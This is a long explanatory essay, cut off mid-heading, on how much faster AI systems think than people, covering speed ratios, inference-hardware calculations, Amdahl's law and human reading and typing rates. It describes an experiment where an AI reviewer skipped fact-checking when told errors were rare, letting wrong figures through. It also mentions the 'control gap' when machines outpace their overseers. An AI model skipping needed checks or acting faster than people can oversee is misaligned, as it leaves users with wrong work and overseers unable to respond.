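# How much faster AI systems think and act than people, and what this means for subjective time and the pace of events

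## What it means for one mind to be faster than another

AI systems now do many kinds of mental work in far less time than people. Researchers disagree about how large the difference is, how large it could become and how much it matters. Some expect machines that think quickly to speed up science and the economy, while others expect slower processes, such as experiments, construction and human decisions, to limit the pace. Philosophers also ask whether a mind that runs faster than a human one would experience more time in each hour on the clock. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "faster" for several different quantities.

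*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 pieces of work from 44 occupations, many of them documents, spreadsheets or slides. The professionals reported that the average task took them 404 minutes. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, produced its version in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster.

That figure of 90 is a speed ratio, which is how many times faster a machine completes a stated piece of work than a person does, in clock time. Clock time is what an ordinary clock measures, so it is the same for the professional, the model and the waiting client. The ratio depends heavily on what the stated work includes. *GDPval*'s graders preferred GPT-5's version to the professional's only 39% of the time. If the professional spends an average of 109 minutes reading each draft, and does the job from scratch whenever the draft falls short,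 the speed ratio for the whole procedure is 1.12. If the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, it is 1.39.

Speed ratios also depend on which human time is used. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents took a median of seven to twelve minutes on audit paperwork that would take a person an estimated two to twelve hours. The ratio of human time to AI time could therefore be anywhere from 10 to about 100, and the human estimates leave out senior review and corrections.

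### Four meanings of "faster"

One meaning of "faster" is lower latency, where latency is the delay between asking for a result and getting it. For language models, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) distinguishes the wait for the first token from the wait for the last. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Someone watching a screen cares about the first wait, while someone who needs a finished spreadsheet cares about the second. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering lengthens both waits.

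"Faster" can also mean higher serial speed, which is how fast a system completes steps that each depend on the one before. To write, a language model runs its whole calculation once, which engineers call a forward pass, to get the next token. It then adds that token to the text and runs the calculation again. Ma and Patterson describe how, when a model reads, the hardware processes all the input tokens at the same time. A model can therefore read a long company filing in parallel but must write its reply one token at a time.

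The rule of one pass per token has exceptions. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, though *FairBatching* (2025) treats this as a limited gain that leaves writing fundamentally sequential. Diffusion models draft every token at once and then improve the draft over repeated rounds, which still have to run one after another.

A third possibility is that more copies work at once. One professional would need about 1,480 hours, or 37 forty-hour weeks, to do all 220 *GDPval* tasks. A company could instead send each task to its own copy of GPT-5 at the same time and have all the results when the slowest copy finished. This would raise throughput, the total work done per second by all copies of a system together, without making any copy faster. The glossary in *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) has separate entries for tokens per second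 for each user and tokens per second for the whole system. If a system serves 100 users at 50 tokens a second each, its throughput is 5,000 tokens a second, but each user still receives only 50 tokens a second.

Serial speed and throughput also compete for the same hardware. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, explains that a chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, and that one reading can serve many requests together. Up to a certain number of requests, adding more does not slow the others. Beyond that number, each new request slows all of them. An operator can increase serial speed by spreading the model over more chips, at a higher cost per token, until the time the chips spend communicating cancels the gain. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes the same trade-off from the users' side. When people expect quick replies, the operator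 cannot group as many requests, so total output falls. A model therefore has no single speed even on fixed hardware, because its speed depends on how many requests the operator groups together.

Copies are most useful when the work can be divided, but they can also help with a single problem. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with several shorter attempts run in parallel. The long chain gave better results for most of the models, but under a time limit the parallel attempts did better because a single chain could not produce enough tokens in time.

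Finally, a system can finish sooner by taking fewer steps, even if each step takes just as long. An experienced accountant who sees at once which line of a statement is wrong saves time this way without doing worse work. But a system can also skip steps that the job needs. In *GDPval*, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that answers without first writing out long reasoning, was 327 times faster than the professionals, while GPT-5 was 90 times faster. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time. With review and rework included, its speed ratio was 0.87, so the professional would have finished sooner alone.

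In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) deliberately produced the same effect. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up any figure in the companies' filings. The drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When told the true rate, the reviewer always checked, and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviews without lookups were faster. The experiment tested only one reviewer model, and its instructions specified the costs of checking and of errors, so the results don't show how often this happens in offices.

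### Two kinds of subjective time

When people write that a fast mind would have more "subjective time", they may mean either thinking time or felt duration. Thinking time is the amount of mental work done in a stretch of clock time, measured in the hours a person would need for it. At face value, GPT-5 did 404 minutes of thinking in four and a half minutes of clock time, though the figure is lower if its drafts are marked down for quality. Felt duration is how long a stretch of time seems to whoever experiences it, if anything is felt at all. A system can have thinking time without felt duration. For example, a pocket calculator can do a clerk's morning of long division in a moment, but nobody supposes that it experiences that moment as long. Whether felt duration would grow with thinking time in a mind that does have experiences depends on disputed theories of what makes time seem long.

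In a well-known passage reproduced in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom moves from thinking time to felt duration within a few lines. He imagines a brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original did. At 10,000 times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. These claims are about thinking time, and the arithmetic holds, since a millionth of a thousand years is just under nine hours. Bostrom then has the emulation watch a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, though at 10,000 times human speed a fall from table height would stretch to only a little over one hour. This claim is about felt duration, so it also assumes that the emulation has experiences and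 that they speed up in proportion to its processing. That assumption is easier to accept for a copy of a human brain than for a language model.

### A faster mind, a better mind and a larger group

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the fast mind a speed superintelligence and distinguished it from quality and collective superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in an online reference work, defines the first kind as having the abilities of an ordinary human mind but working much faster. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the second as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do things that people cannot do in practice, however long they take. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom thought each kind would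 be good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually build the others.

Speed is easily confused with numbers, since ten minds and one mind at ten times the speed supply the same thinking time per hour. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group, gives reasons to prefer the single fast mind. A group needs work that splits into parts, its members spend time communicating, and no member finishes a part any sooner than before. One person at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The post also covers one advantage of the group, its variety of knowledge and approaches, and replies that a fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. That reply works for methods the mind already knows how to use, but it is weaker where the variety comes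 from different lives and different training.

By one commenter's count on the post, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The count was not published, so it deserves little weight. He attributed the decline to the scientific community's limited attention for new work, while another commenter said that people had solved the easy problems first. A single fast mind that remembers all its own results might escape a limit on attention, but if the remaining problems are harder, it would run into them too, only sooner.

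### Amdahl's law and the pace of events

The large gap between 90 and 1.12 in the *GDPval* figures has a general explanation, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of clock time, and a share *f* of that time goes on work that a machine can do *s* times faster. The fast share shrinks from *f* to *f*/*s*. The rest, 1 − *f*, takes as long as it ever did. The whole job therefore speeds up by

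1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

A ten-day project with eight days of thinking and two days of waiting for a laboratory has *f* = 0.8. A mind 100 times faster cuts the thinking to 0.08 days, so the project takes 2.08 days, a speed-up of 4.8. A mind 1,000 times faster raises the speed-up to 4.98. However large *s* is, the speed-up cannot exceed 5, because the two days of waiting are a bottleneck, a part of the process that does not speed up and so limits the whole.

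In *GDPval*, the time a person needs to review the model's work limits the speedup. Lijo points out that review takes 109 minutes, or 27% of the 404 minutes the job originally took, so even an instant and flawless model could make the reviewed job at most 3.7 times faster. With GPT-5's actual drafting time, the limit is 3.6. How far the true speedup falls below that depends on what happens to drafts judged worse than the human version. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the professional would redo them completely, which is harsh, since other experts most often rated these drafts acceptable, though worse than the human version. If every fault were trivial to fix, the speedup would be close to 3.6.

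In the formula, the job and its slow part are fixed, but either can change. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people may use a fast machine to attempt a bigger job in the same time. In the ten-day project, a mind 100 times faster could do 800 days' worth of thinking in its eight days. It is an open question whether that much extra thought would yield a much better result from the same two days of laboratory work, and a great deal in the economics of fast AI depends on the answer.

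Review, the slow part, can also shrink. In a separate test, Lijo found no errors in 140 briefs that an AI model had drafted, so review could have stopped. At the costs he assumed, however, skipping review was justified only after about 67 drafts had passed inspection without an error.

The speed of thinking is a property of a mind, while the pace of events is how much changes in the world per unit of clock time. The pace of events depends as much on what else a change requires as on thinking speed. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, a job that is 10% thinking speeds up by a factor of 1.1, and one that is 99% thinking by a factor of 50. The same holds for a whole field of science, whose research speed-up is how many times faster it advances than it would have without the AI systems. Physical limits widen the gap between thinking speed and the pace of events. Sandberg (2018) observes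 in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that computation is still far from its physical speed limit, while communication and sensing have already reached theirs.

When nearly every step takes place inside computers, as in electronic trading or an attack on a network, events can move at close to machine speed. Sandberg says the benefits of such speed include timeliness and earlier results, and the dangers include losing control when people cannot track a fast change. The control gap is the difference between how fast a process changes and how fast its overseers can notice and respond, and it can open even when the machine is no wiser than its overseers.

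### The kinds of evidence

No single method measures all of these quantities. Calculations from the properties of chips and neurons can set limits on serial speed, but they don't show how much useful thought each step contains. Measured reading and writing speeds are more reliable, though they don't measure the quality of the thought either. Trials that time whole tasks can include checking and rework, but they cover only particular workers, tasks and models, and the models soon go out of date. Market crashes and computer intrusions show what happens when machines act before people can respond, but they are a skewed sample because people study the cases that went wrong.

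To study research and growth, economists build models in which the share of work that machines can speed up changes over time. Their conclusions depend heavily on how well cheap thinking can replace scarce experiments, labour and materials. Felt duration is harder to study because nobody can measure it in a machine. The evidence comes from human experience, studies of animals whose senses work at different rates, and philosophical argument. Thought experiments about fast and slow minds living together can test whether an idea is consistent, but not how likely it is. Forecasts give numerical estimates of the coming pace, which are judgements that later events can check.

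## Calculations of how fast a machine could think

The simplest way to estimate the speed of machine thought is to compare the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts a neuron's peak firing rate at about 200 times a second and an ordinary processor's clock speed at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at up to 120 metres a second, while optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster. If a machine did as much in each clock cycle as a brain does in each round of firing, it would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

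One clock cycle does much less than one round of neural firing, so people who use this argument usually lower their estimate of the speedup to account for the difference. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. It assumes that 1,000 transistor operations are needed to match each firing, and still estimates that a machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

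The 1,000 operations are only those that must happen one after another. A neuron may do far more work than that, but separate circuits can do independent parts of it at the same time. The total therefore affects the machine's size and power consumption, while the longest chain of dependent steps, the serial depth, sets its speed. The supplement describes 1,000 steps as generous for passing on one firing. This figure leaves out how a neuron "decides" whether to fire. The supplement says it would be surprising if that process needed well over a thousand steps in series, but acknowledges that scientists don't agree on what it takes to simulate.

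The argument also assumes a machine with separate circuits for every neuron, all working at once. Nobody has built one, and the figure is a claim about what physics permits. Today's AI chips have far fewer circuits, which take turns working through billions of parameters, so their speed needs a different calculation.

### From clock cycles to tokens

Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that comparing chip clock rates with neuron firing rates is misleading, because a chip does nothing useful for a language model in a single cycle. His example is the A100, an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that many AI companies used at the time. It runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 0.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the next nearest takes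 200 to 350.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. According to Erdil, an A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to complete even the smallest matrix multiplication. That is more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip's circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds.

A typical large model has about 100 layers, and each layer contains at least two multiplications that must run in sequence. Erdil calculates that 200 multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, which is the time for one forward pass. This allows 50 tokens a second in any one reply, although the chip can work on many replies at the same time. Providers have since gone well past 50 tokens a second, so that figure is better read as the speed of one chip working efficiently than as a limit.

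Erdil also argues that speed means little without quality. Anyone can generate random tokens extremely fast, and a model with fewer layers produces each token sooner but writes worse text. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, took less time per token than GPT-4, but Erdil would say GPT-4 thinks faster on any difficult task because it gets further. He adds that the reasoning that makes GPT-4 faster than a person would also make a pocket calculator faster than GPT-4.

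He therefore prefers to compare total computation. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A forward pass of a leading model in 2024 took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so the brain would have enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this compares only throughput, and does not show that a brain could produce tokens in sequence at that rate. If each of the 200 multiplications took one round of firing, at 200 rounds a second, a single token would take one second.

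One reader of the post objected that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, which is easily 100 times what a developer writes. The reader conceded that models at the time could produce little besides routine code. Another reader agreed that dividing the clock rate by the firing rate is the wrong calculation, but still expected future systems to think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil answered that if AI systems did become that much faster at any given task, the cause would be higher throughput or better software, not low latency.

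Another reply was based on power consumption. A processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of chip, compared with about 0.01 watts for a brain, and engineers can usually turn extra power into speed. Thinking could therefore become much faster once somebody can run the brain's method of thinking on a chip, which is the difficult part. The figure for the processor counts only a slice of silicon one millimetre thick and ignores the space needed for cooling.

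### Splitting one multiplication over many chips

Two years before Erdil's post, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked how quickly a forward pass could run if many chips shared each multiplication. Erdil later used this work as a starting point for his 2025 model of inference (running an AI model after it has been trained).

Steinhardt's calculation cuts the matrix into square blocks, with *m* rows and *m* columns, and gives each chip one block. Suppose that the chip handles *b* requests at once. For every number in the block and every request, it does one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*m*²*b* operations. It also has to move the block, the inputs and the outputs through its memory. At two bytes per number, this comes to 2*m*² + 4*mb* bytes. A chip that does *C* operations and moves *M* bytes a second needs

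- 2*m*²*b*/*C* seconds for the arithmetic
- (2*m*² + 4*mb*)/*M* seconds for the memory.

The chip can do both at once, so the longer time counts. When a block shrinks, its arithmetic shrinks faster than its data, and below a certain size the circuits spend part of their time waiting for memory. If *b* equals *m*, the two times are 2*m*³/*C* and 6*m*²/*M*, and they are equal when *m* = 3*C*/*M*. This is the smallest block that keeps the chip fully busy, and putting it back into the arithmetic time gives

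54*C*² / *M*³

An A100 does 312 trillion operations and moves about 2 trillion bytes a second, so the block measures 468 by 468 and takes 0.7 microseconds. The chips also have to exchange results over a network. For *N* chips in a machine with a network link of *B* bytes a second, a slow link requires larger blocks, and the time becomes

8*C*²*N* / (*B*²(*M* − *B*/√*N*))

With eight chips and a link of 2 trillion bytes a second, this comes to 1.2 microseconds. Steinhardt then allowed for chips that reach only 30–50% of their peak and for about 1.5 microseconds of fixed delay, which raised the estimate to 4 or 5 microseconds per multiplication. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, needs 160 multiplications in sequence, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. An operator would have to spread a large model over some 500 to 2,000 chips to reach that speed.

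Erdil's estimate of 20 milliseconds is almost 30 times longer than Steinhardt's. Erdil assumes 200 multiplications instead of 160, which accounts for a factor of only 1.25. The remaining factor of about 23 comes from the time for each multiplication. Erdil uses 100 microseconds, the time one chip must work on a multiplication to use its circuits well, while Steinhardt splits each multiplication among hundreds of chips.

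Erdil and Steinhardt also disagree about fixed delays. Erdil puts the smallest possible multiplication at 4.5 microseconds, which is as long as Steinhardt allows for an entire multiplication, including the arithmetic. If Erdil's minimum is right, Steinhardt's forward pass would take more than a millisecond, which is still far less than 20 milliseconds.

### Buying speed with idle chips

An operator who can afford to leave chips partly idle can go faster still. Suppose each chip gets a block smaller by a factor of *k* in both dimensions and handles *k* times fewer requests. Its arithmetic falls by a factor of *k*³, because it depends on both block dimensions and the number of requests. The data it moves falls only by a factor of *k*², so moving data now takes longer than the arithmetic and determines how long the multiplication takes. The multiplication takes 1/*k*² as long, but the chip does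 useful arithmetic for only 1/*k* of that time.

With *k* = 2, the operator uses eight times as many chips to serve the same requests. Each token arrives in a quarter of the time and costs twice as much. With *k* = 10, each token would arrive in a hundredth of the time at ten times the cost. If this scaling continued to hold, anyone willing to pay could have nearly any speed.

The rule leaves out fixed delays, however, and Steinhardt noted that it stops working when they become important. By his figures, they already matter when *k* is 2. At full efficiency, a multiplication on A100s takes 2.7 microseconds, of which 1.5 are fixed delay. Setting *k* to 2 reduces the other 1.2 microseconds to 0.3, so the total falls to 1.8 microseconds, which is 1.5 times faster instead of four. By Amdahl's law, the delay limits the speedup to 1.8 times for any value of *k*.

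### Where communication ends the gain

In practice the delay also grows as the operator adds chips. After each multiplication, the chips have to combine their partial results before the next one can start. Erdil works out the consequences in a simplified version of his 2025 model. If *N* chips share a model, each exchange involves about √*N* of them, because the operator cuts the matrices in both directions. The results travel twice around a ring of these chips, at about one microsecond per hop. The time for each token is then

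2*a*(√*N* − 1) + *R*/*N*

Here *R* is the time one chip would need to read all the model's parameters from memory, and *a* is the number of layers times four exchanges per layer times the time for one hop.

More chips shorten the reading but lengthen the exchanges, so even an operator with unlimited money would reach the highest speed at a finite number of chips. Setting the derivative of the total time to zero gives *N* = (*R*/*a*)^(2/3).

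Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, so *a* is 320 microseconds. On Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, *R* is about 42 milliseconds. The model is therefore fastest on 26 chips, where it produces a token every 4.3 milliseconds. On 100 chips, a token would take 6.2 milliseconds. Chinchilla has the same number of parameters and layers, so the estimates for a model of this size range from Steinhardt's 0.7 milliseconds per token to the 20 milliseconds in Erdil's earlier post.

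The simplified model gives these maximum speeds on H100s:

| Model | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 966 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.3 | 234 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 148 | 42 |
| PaLM-540B | 11.6 | 86 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 17.9 | 56 | 173 |

The GPT-4 row depends on an unofficial account of how OpenAI built the model. Real systems should be slower than these figures, because the simplified model leaves out the time it takes to start each operation. For example, Erdil notes that on an eight-chip H100 machine, one common way of combining results takes 30 microseconds even when the chips have only a single byte to share. His full model includes such delays and gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, even though it assumes half as many bits per parameter as the simplified model, which by itself would raise the speed.

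For large models, the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to *a*^(2/3) times *R*^(1/3). Halving *a*, the time for each hop, would therefore raise the speed by 59%, while doubling the memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read from memory, would halve *R* and raise the speed by only 26%. Groq's chips provide a rough check. They read memory about 24 times faster than an Nvidia H100, so the formula predicts that they would generate tokens about 2.9 times faster (the cube root of 24) if nothing else differed. Erdil found that Groq's service was generally two to three times faster than the fastest one on Nvidia chips.

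Larger models are slower because they have more parameters to read and usually more layers, each with its own exchanges. Together, these make speed fall with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Google's measurements on its PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at best. Scaling up from the smallest by the square-root rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

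New chips have raised the maximum speed of AI models less than the chips' advertised arithmetic speeds would suggest. In Erdil's full model, the maximum for Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of only 45% over two generations, although the number of chips Llama needs falls greatly.

More recent measurements also point to large fixed delays. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 newer Nvidia chips. Each rack can read all the parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds. The best fit to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 included a delay of 5 milliseconds per token on top of the time for reading and arithmetic. That delay alone is seven times as long as Steinhardt's whole forward pass. The test runs covered a variety of set-ups, so engineers who cared only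 about speed could probably reduce the delay.

Communication is not always the main obstacle, though. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a single device's maximum speed by dividing its memory bandwidth by the size of the model. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second cannot run a four-gigabyte model faster than about 19 tokens a second, and current flagship phones come close to that.

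Memory also matters more for long texts, because the model has to read back its stored data about all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. *LIMINAL* (2025) examined a 405-billion-parameter Llama model working on a text of 128,000 tokens. With memory like an H100's, 128 chips with slow communication outperformed eight chips with very fast communication. Communication delay became a leading factor only when memory was about ten times faster.

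### Several tokens from one pass

All these estimates assume one token per forward pass. Speculative decoding gets around this without changing the quality of the text. Erdil describes the procedure:

1. The small model writes a few tokens, say four, and records how probable it considered each one.
2. The large model reads all four in a single pass and works out how probable it considers each one.
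3. The system accepts a token outright if the large model considers it at least as probable as the small model did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, favouring tokens that the small model had underrated. Then the small model starts a new draft.

The rules for accepting and replacing tokens ensure that each possible text comes out exactly as often as if the large model had written it alone. If the system accepts each token with probability *α* and the draft has *γ* tokens, an average round produces

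(1 − *α*^*γ*) / (1 − *α*)

tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for models in the Llama series. At 0.8, a draft of four yields 2.95 tokens for each pass of the large model.

Drafting also takes time. At the speeds in the table, Llama 3 8B would need 4.1 milliseconds to draft four tokens, and the 70B model would need 4.3 milliseconds to check them. This would reduce the time per token from 4.3 to 2.9 milliseconds. Larger models gain more because drafting takes a smaller share of the time. In Erdil's full model, drafting roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token. Epoch AI gives a speedup of three times for the best current methods, measured as writing throughput with a fixed number of users.

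Each token added to the draft brings a smaller gain. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the average cannot exceed five tokens per pass, however long the draft is. The gain also depends on the text, because a small model can easily guess the end of a stock phrase but fails more often where the large model's choice is hard to predict.

### Physical limits

Sandberg discusses four limits that would remain no matter what hardware people built: how fast a component can switch, how far apart the parts of a fast system can be, how much signal a fast sensor can collect, and how quickly machines can move matter.

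Processors switch far more slowly than physics allows. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* to change from one state to a clearly different one, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery, this is about a millionth of a nanosecond. A processor running at 2 billion cycles a second could in principle run about 500,000 times faster before it reached that limit. In practice, heat limits chips to around 5 billion cycles a second.

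Distance is a much closer limit. A signal that travels a distance *L* and back at speed *v* takes 2*L*/*v* seconds. In that time, a processor with a clock rate of *f* completes

2*Lf* / *v*

cycles. The delay in cycles therefore grows with the clock rate, so a faster system has to be smaller if its parts are to stay equally in touch. At 2 billion cycles a second, a part must be within 7.5 centimetres for a question and its answer to fit into one cycle, even at the speed of light. In a brain, a signal at 120 metres a second can go ten centimetres and back in a third of the time between firings. An electronic machine of the same size at 2 billion cycles would wait 1.3 cycles, so relative to its own pace it would be four times less closely connected than the brain.

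An engineer who works on AI chips, replying to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, suggested giving every connection in a neural network its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion parameters would then need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an H100 chip contains. The engineer estimated that such hardware could run one to two million times faster than a brain, assuming the brain takes 1,000 steps a second.

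Erdil objected that a network with 10^15 connections would cover about two square kilometres. Light crosses a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so a machine whose parts all shared one clock could be at most 300 times faster than the brain. The engineer answered that designers would divide the network among about 10,000 chips, each with its own clock, and join them with optical links. Erdil replied that signals would still have to cross the machine for each token. The formula supports his point, since a round trip over one kilometre takes almost 12,000 cycles at an H100's clock rate. A design that keeps neighbouring layers close together would avoid most long trips, but nobody has worked one out at that scale.

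The same formula applies to separate minds. A message to the other side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. A person hardly notices the wait, but a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do more than two minutes' worth of human thinking before the answer came.

Fast sensors have to work with weak signals. If each point in a camera's image collects 10,000 photons in a hundredth of a second, random variation in the count is about 1%. In an exposure 1,000 times shorter, each point collects ten photons, and the variation is about 30%. A fast mind could therefore take images more often, but each would be noisier unless it had brighter light or a larger lens.

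Actuators, the motors and other parts that move things, fall behind even sooner. A motor needs 100 times the force to move a robot's arm the same distance in a tenth of the time, and 10,000 times the force to do it in a hundredth of the time. That much force would break most robot arms.

### How many steps a thought needs

These calculations give the time for one step, such as a clock cycle, a multiplication or a token. A speed ratio also depends on how many steps a given thought takes, and that number can't be found from the properties of chips or neurons.

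The engineer who replied to Erdil observed that people can respond to an event in about 300 milliseconds, a third of which is taken up by signals travelling to and from the brain. At 1,000 steps a second, that leaves time for just under 200 neural steps in sequence. A forward pass of a large model contains a similar number of multiplications in sequence. If the two kinds of step were equivalent, which there is no good reason to assume, the machine would be 15 times faster than a person at Erdil's 20 milliseconds per forward pass and more than 400 times faster at Steinhardt's 0.7. If neurons fired 200 times a second instead, the brain would have time for only about 40 steps, and each would have to achieve more.

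The time a longer thought takes is harder to calculate because the number of tokens varies. At 4.3 milliseconds per token, a model that answers in 100 tokens needs less than half a second, while one that first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning needs almost a minute and a half. Engineers may also be able to shorten these times. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern starts from a programming task that took fast commercial hardware 1.5 seconds and guesses that improvements could cut this to about ten milliseconds. Some of these improvements make the circuits faster, for example by permanently wiring a single model into a chip. Others reduce the number of steps, for example by shortening the written reasoning, training the model to reach the same result in a few passes, or using tokens that each stand for a larger piece of a program. Nobody has combined these methods,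 so it is unclear how much they would reduce the quality of the results.

A machine that takes each step quickly can still be slow overall if it needs many more steps, as chess shows. Computers of the 1990s examined positions far faster than any person, but Erdil says that in 1997 a program on a home computer could match the best players only if it had orders of magnitude more time than they did. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because the number of positions grows exponentially with each move ahead and home computers had little memory. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level, needed supercomputer hardware to do so in the time allowed.

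## Measured rates of reading, writing and thinking in people and models

Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis, *How many words do we read per minute?*, covered 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Non-fiction is slower because its words are longer. Most adults read it at between 175 and 300 words a minute. In 1901 Edmund Huey timed twenty university students reading pages from a novel and found that they read more than 300 words a minute. Later researchers came to treat 300 as the normal rate for adults, which the meta-analysis found was too high.

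Reading speed also varies with the text and the task. In one old test, students read short paragraphs at primary-school level and marked a word that didn't fit. They read about 309 words a minute. On two similar tests with harder paragraphs, the rates were 212 and 154 words a minute, though the odd words may also have been harder to spot.

The eyes partly limit reading speed. They stop about four times a second and take in about seven letters clearly at each stop, which makes 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words once spaces are included. Understanding seems to set a similar limit. In 1982 the reading researcher Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, some in print and some aloud. The amount people understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute in both forms. In other experiments, listeners began to lose the meaning below that speed.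 Brysbaert concludes that people read about as fast as they can follow speech, and accepts earlier evidence that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

People produce language more slowly than they read it. They read aloud at an average of 183 words a minute and converse at about 160. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 136 million keystrokes in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute, and only a small fraction reached 120. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that people type about 36 words a minute on smartphones. It gives the record for implants that turn brain activity into words as 78 words a minute, which is still slower than conversation.

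### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured many activities in bits, because words per minute can't be used to compare a typist with someone who memorises playing cards. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten bits can identify one of about 1,000 equally likely possibilities. To find a person's rate, they estimated how many different results the person could have produced in the time available, counting only differences that mattered to the task. For example, pressing a key slightly harder adds no bits because the typed text stays the same.

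An expert who types 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit for someone who has read the text before it, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Slow fingers don't explain the low figure. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits a second before he began to solve it. Zheng and Meister collected these and other figures:

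| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in a laboratory test | about 5 |
| Playing *Tetris* at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
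| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" summarises human performance as about 10 bits a second, although the highest rates in its table are ten times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from different ways of counting bits. At one bit per character, Brysbaert's average reading speed for non-fiction is about 20 bits a second, well below the 28 to 45 that the table gives for reading.

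The same problem affects speech. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found an average of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research organisation CNRS, a syllable carries between five and eight bits depending on the language. Speakers of languages with less information in each syllable compensate by speaking more syllables a second. But a listener who also uses grammar and the topic to guess what comes next learns less from each syllable. The method used for the typist gives only 13 bits a second for speech at 160 words a minute. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a separate estimate, also about 13 bits a second,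 for information at the level of words.

### What the ten bits leave out

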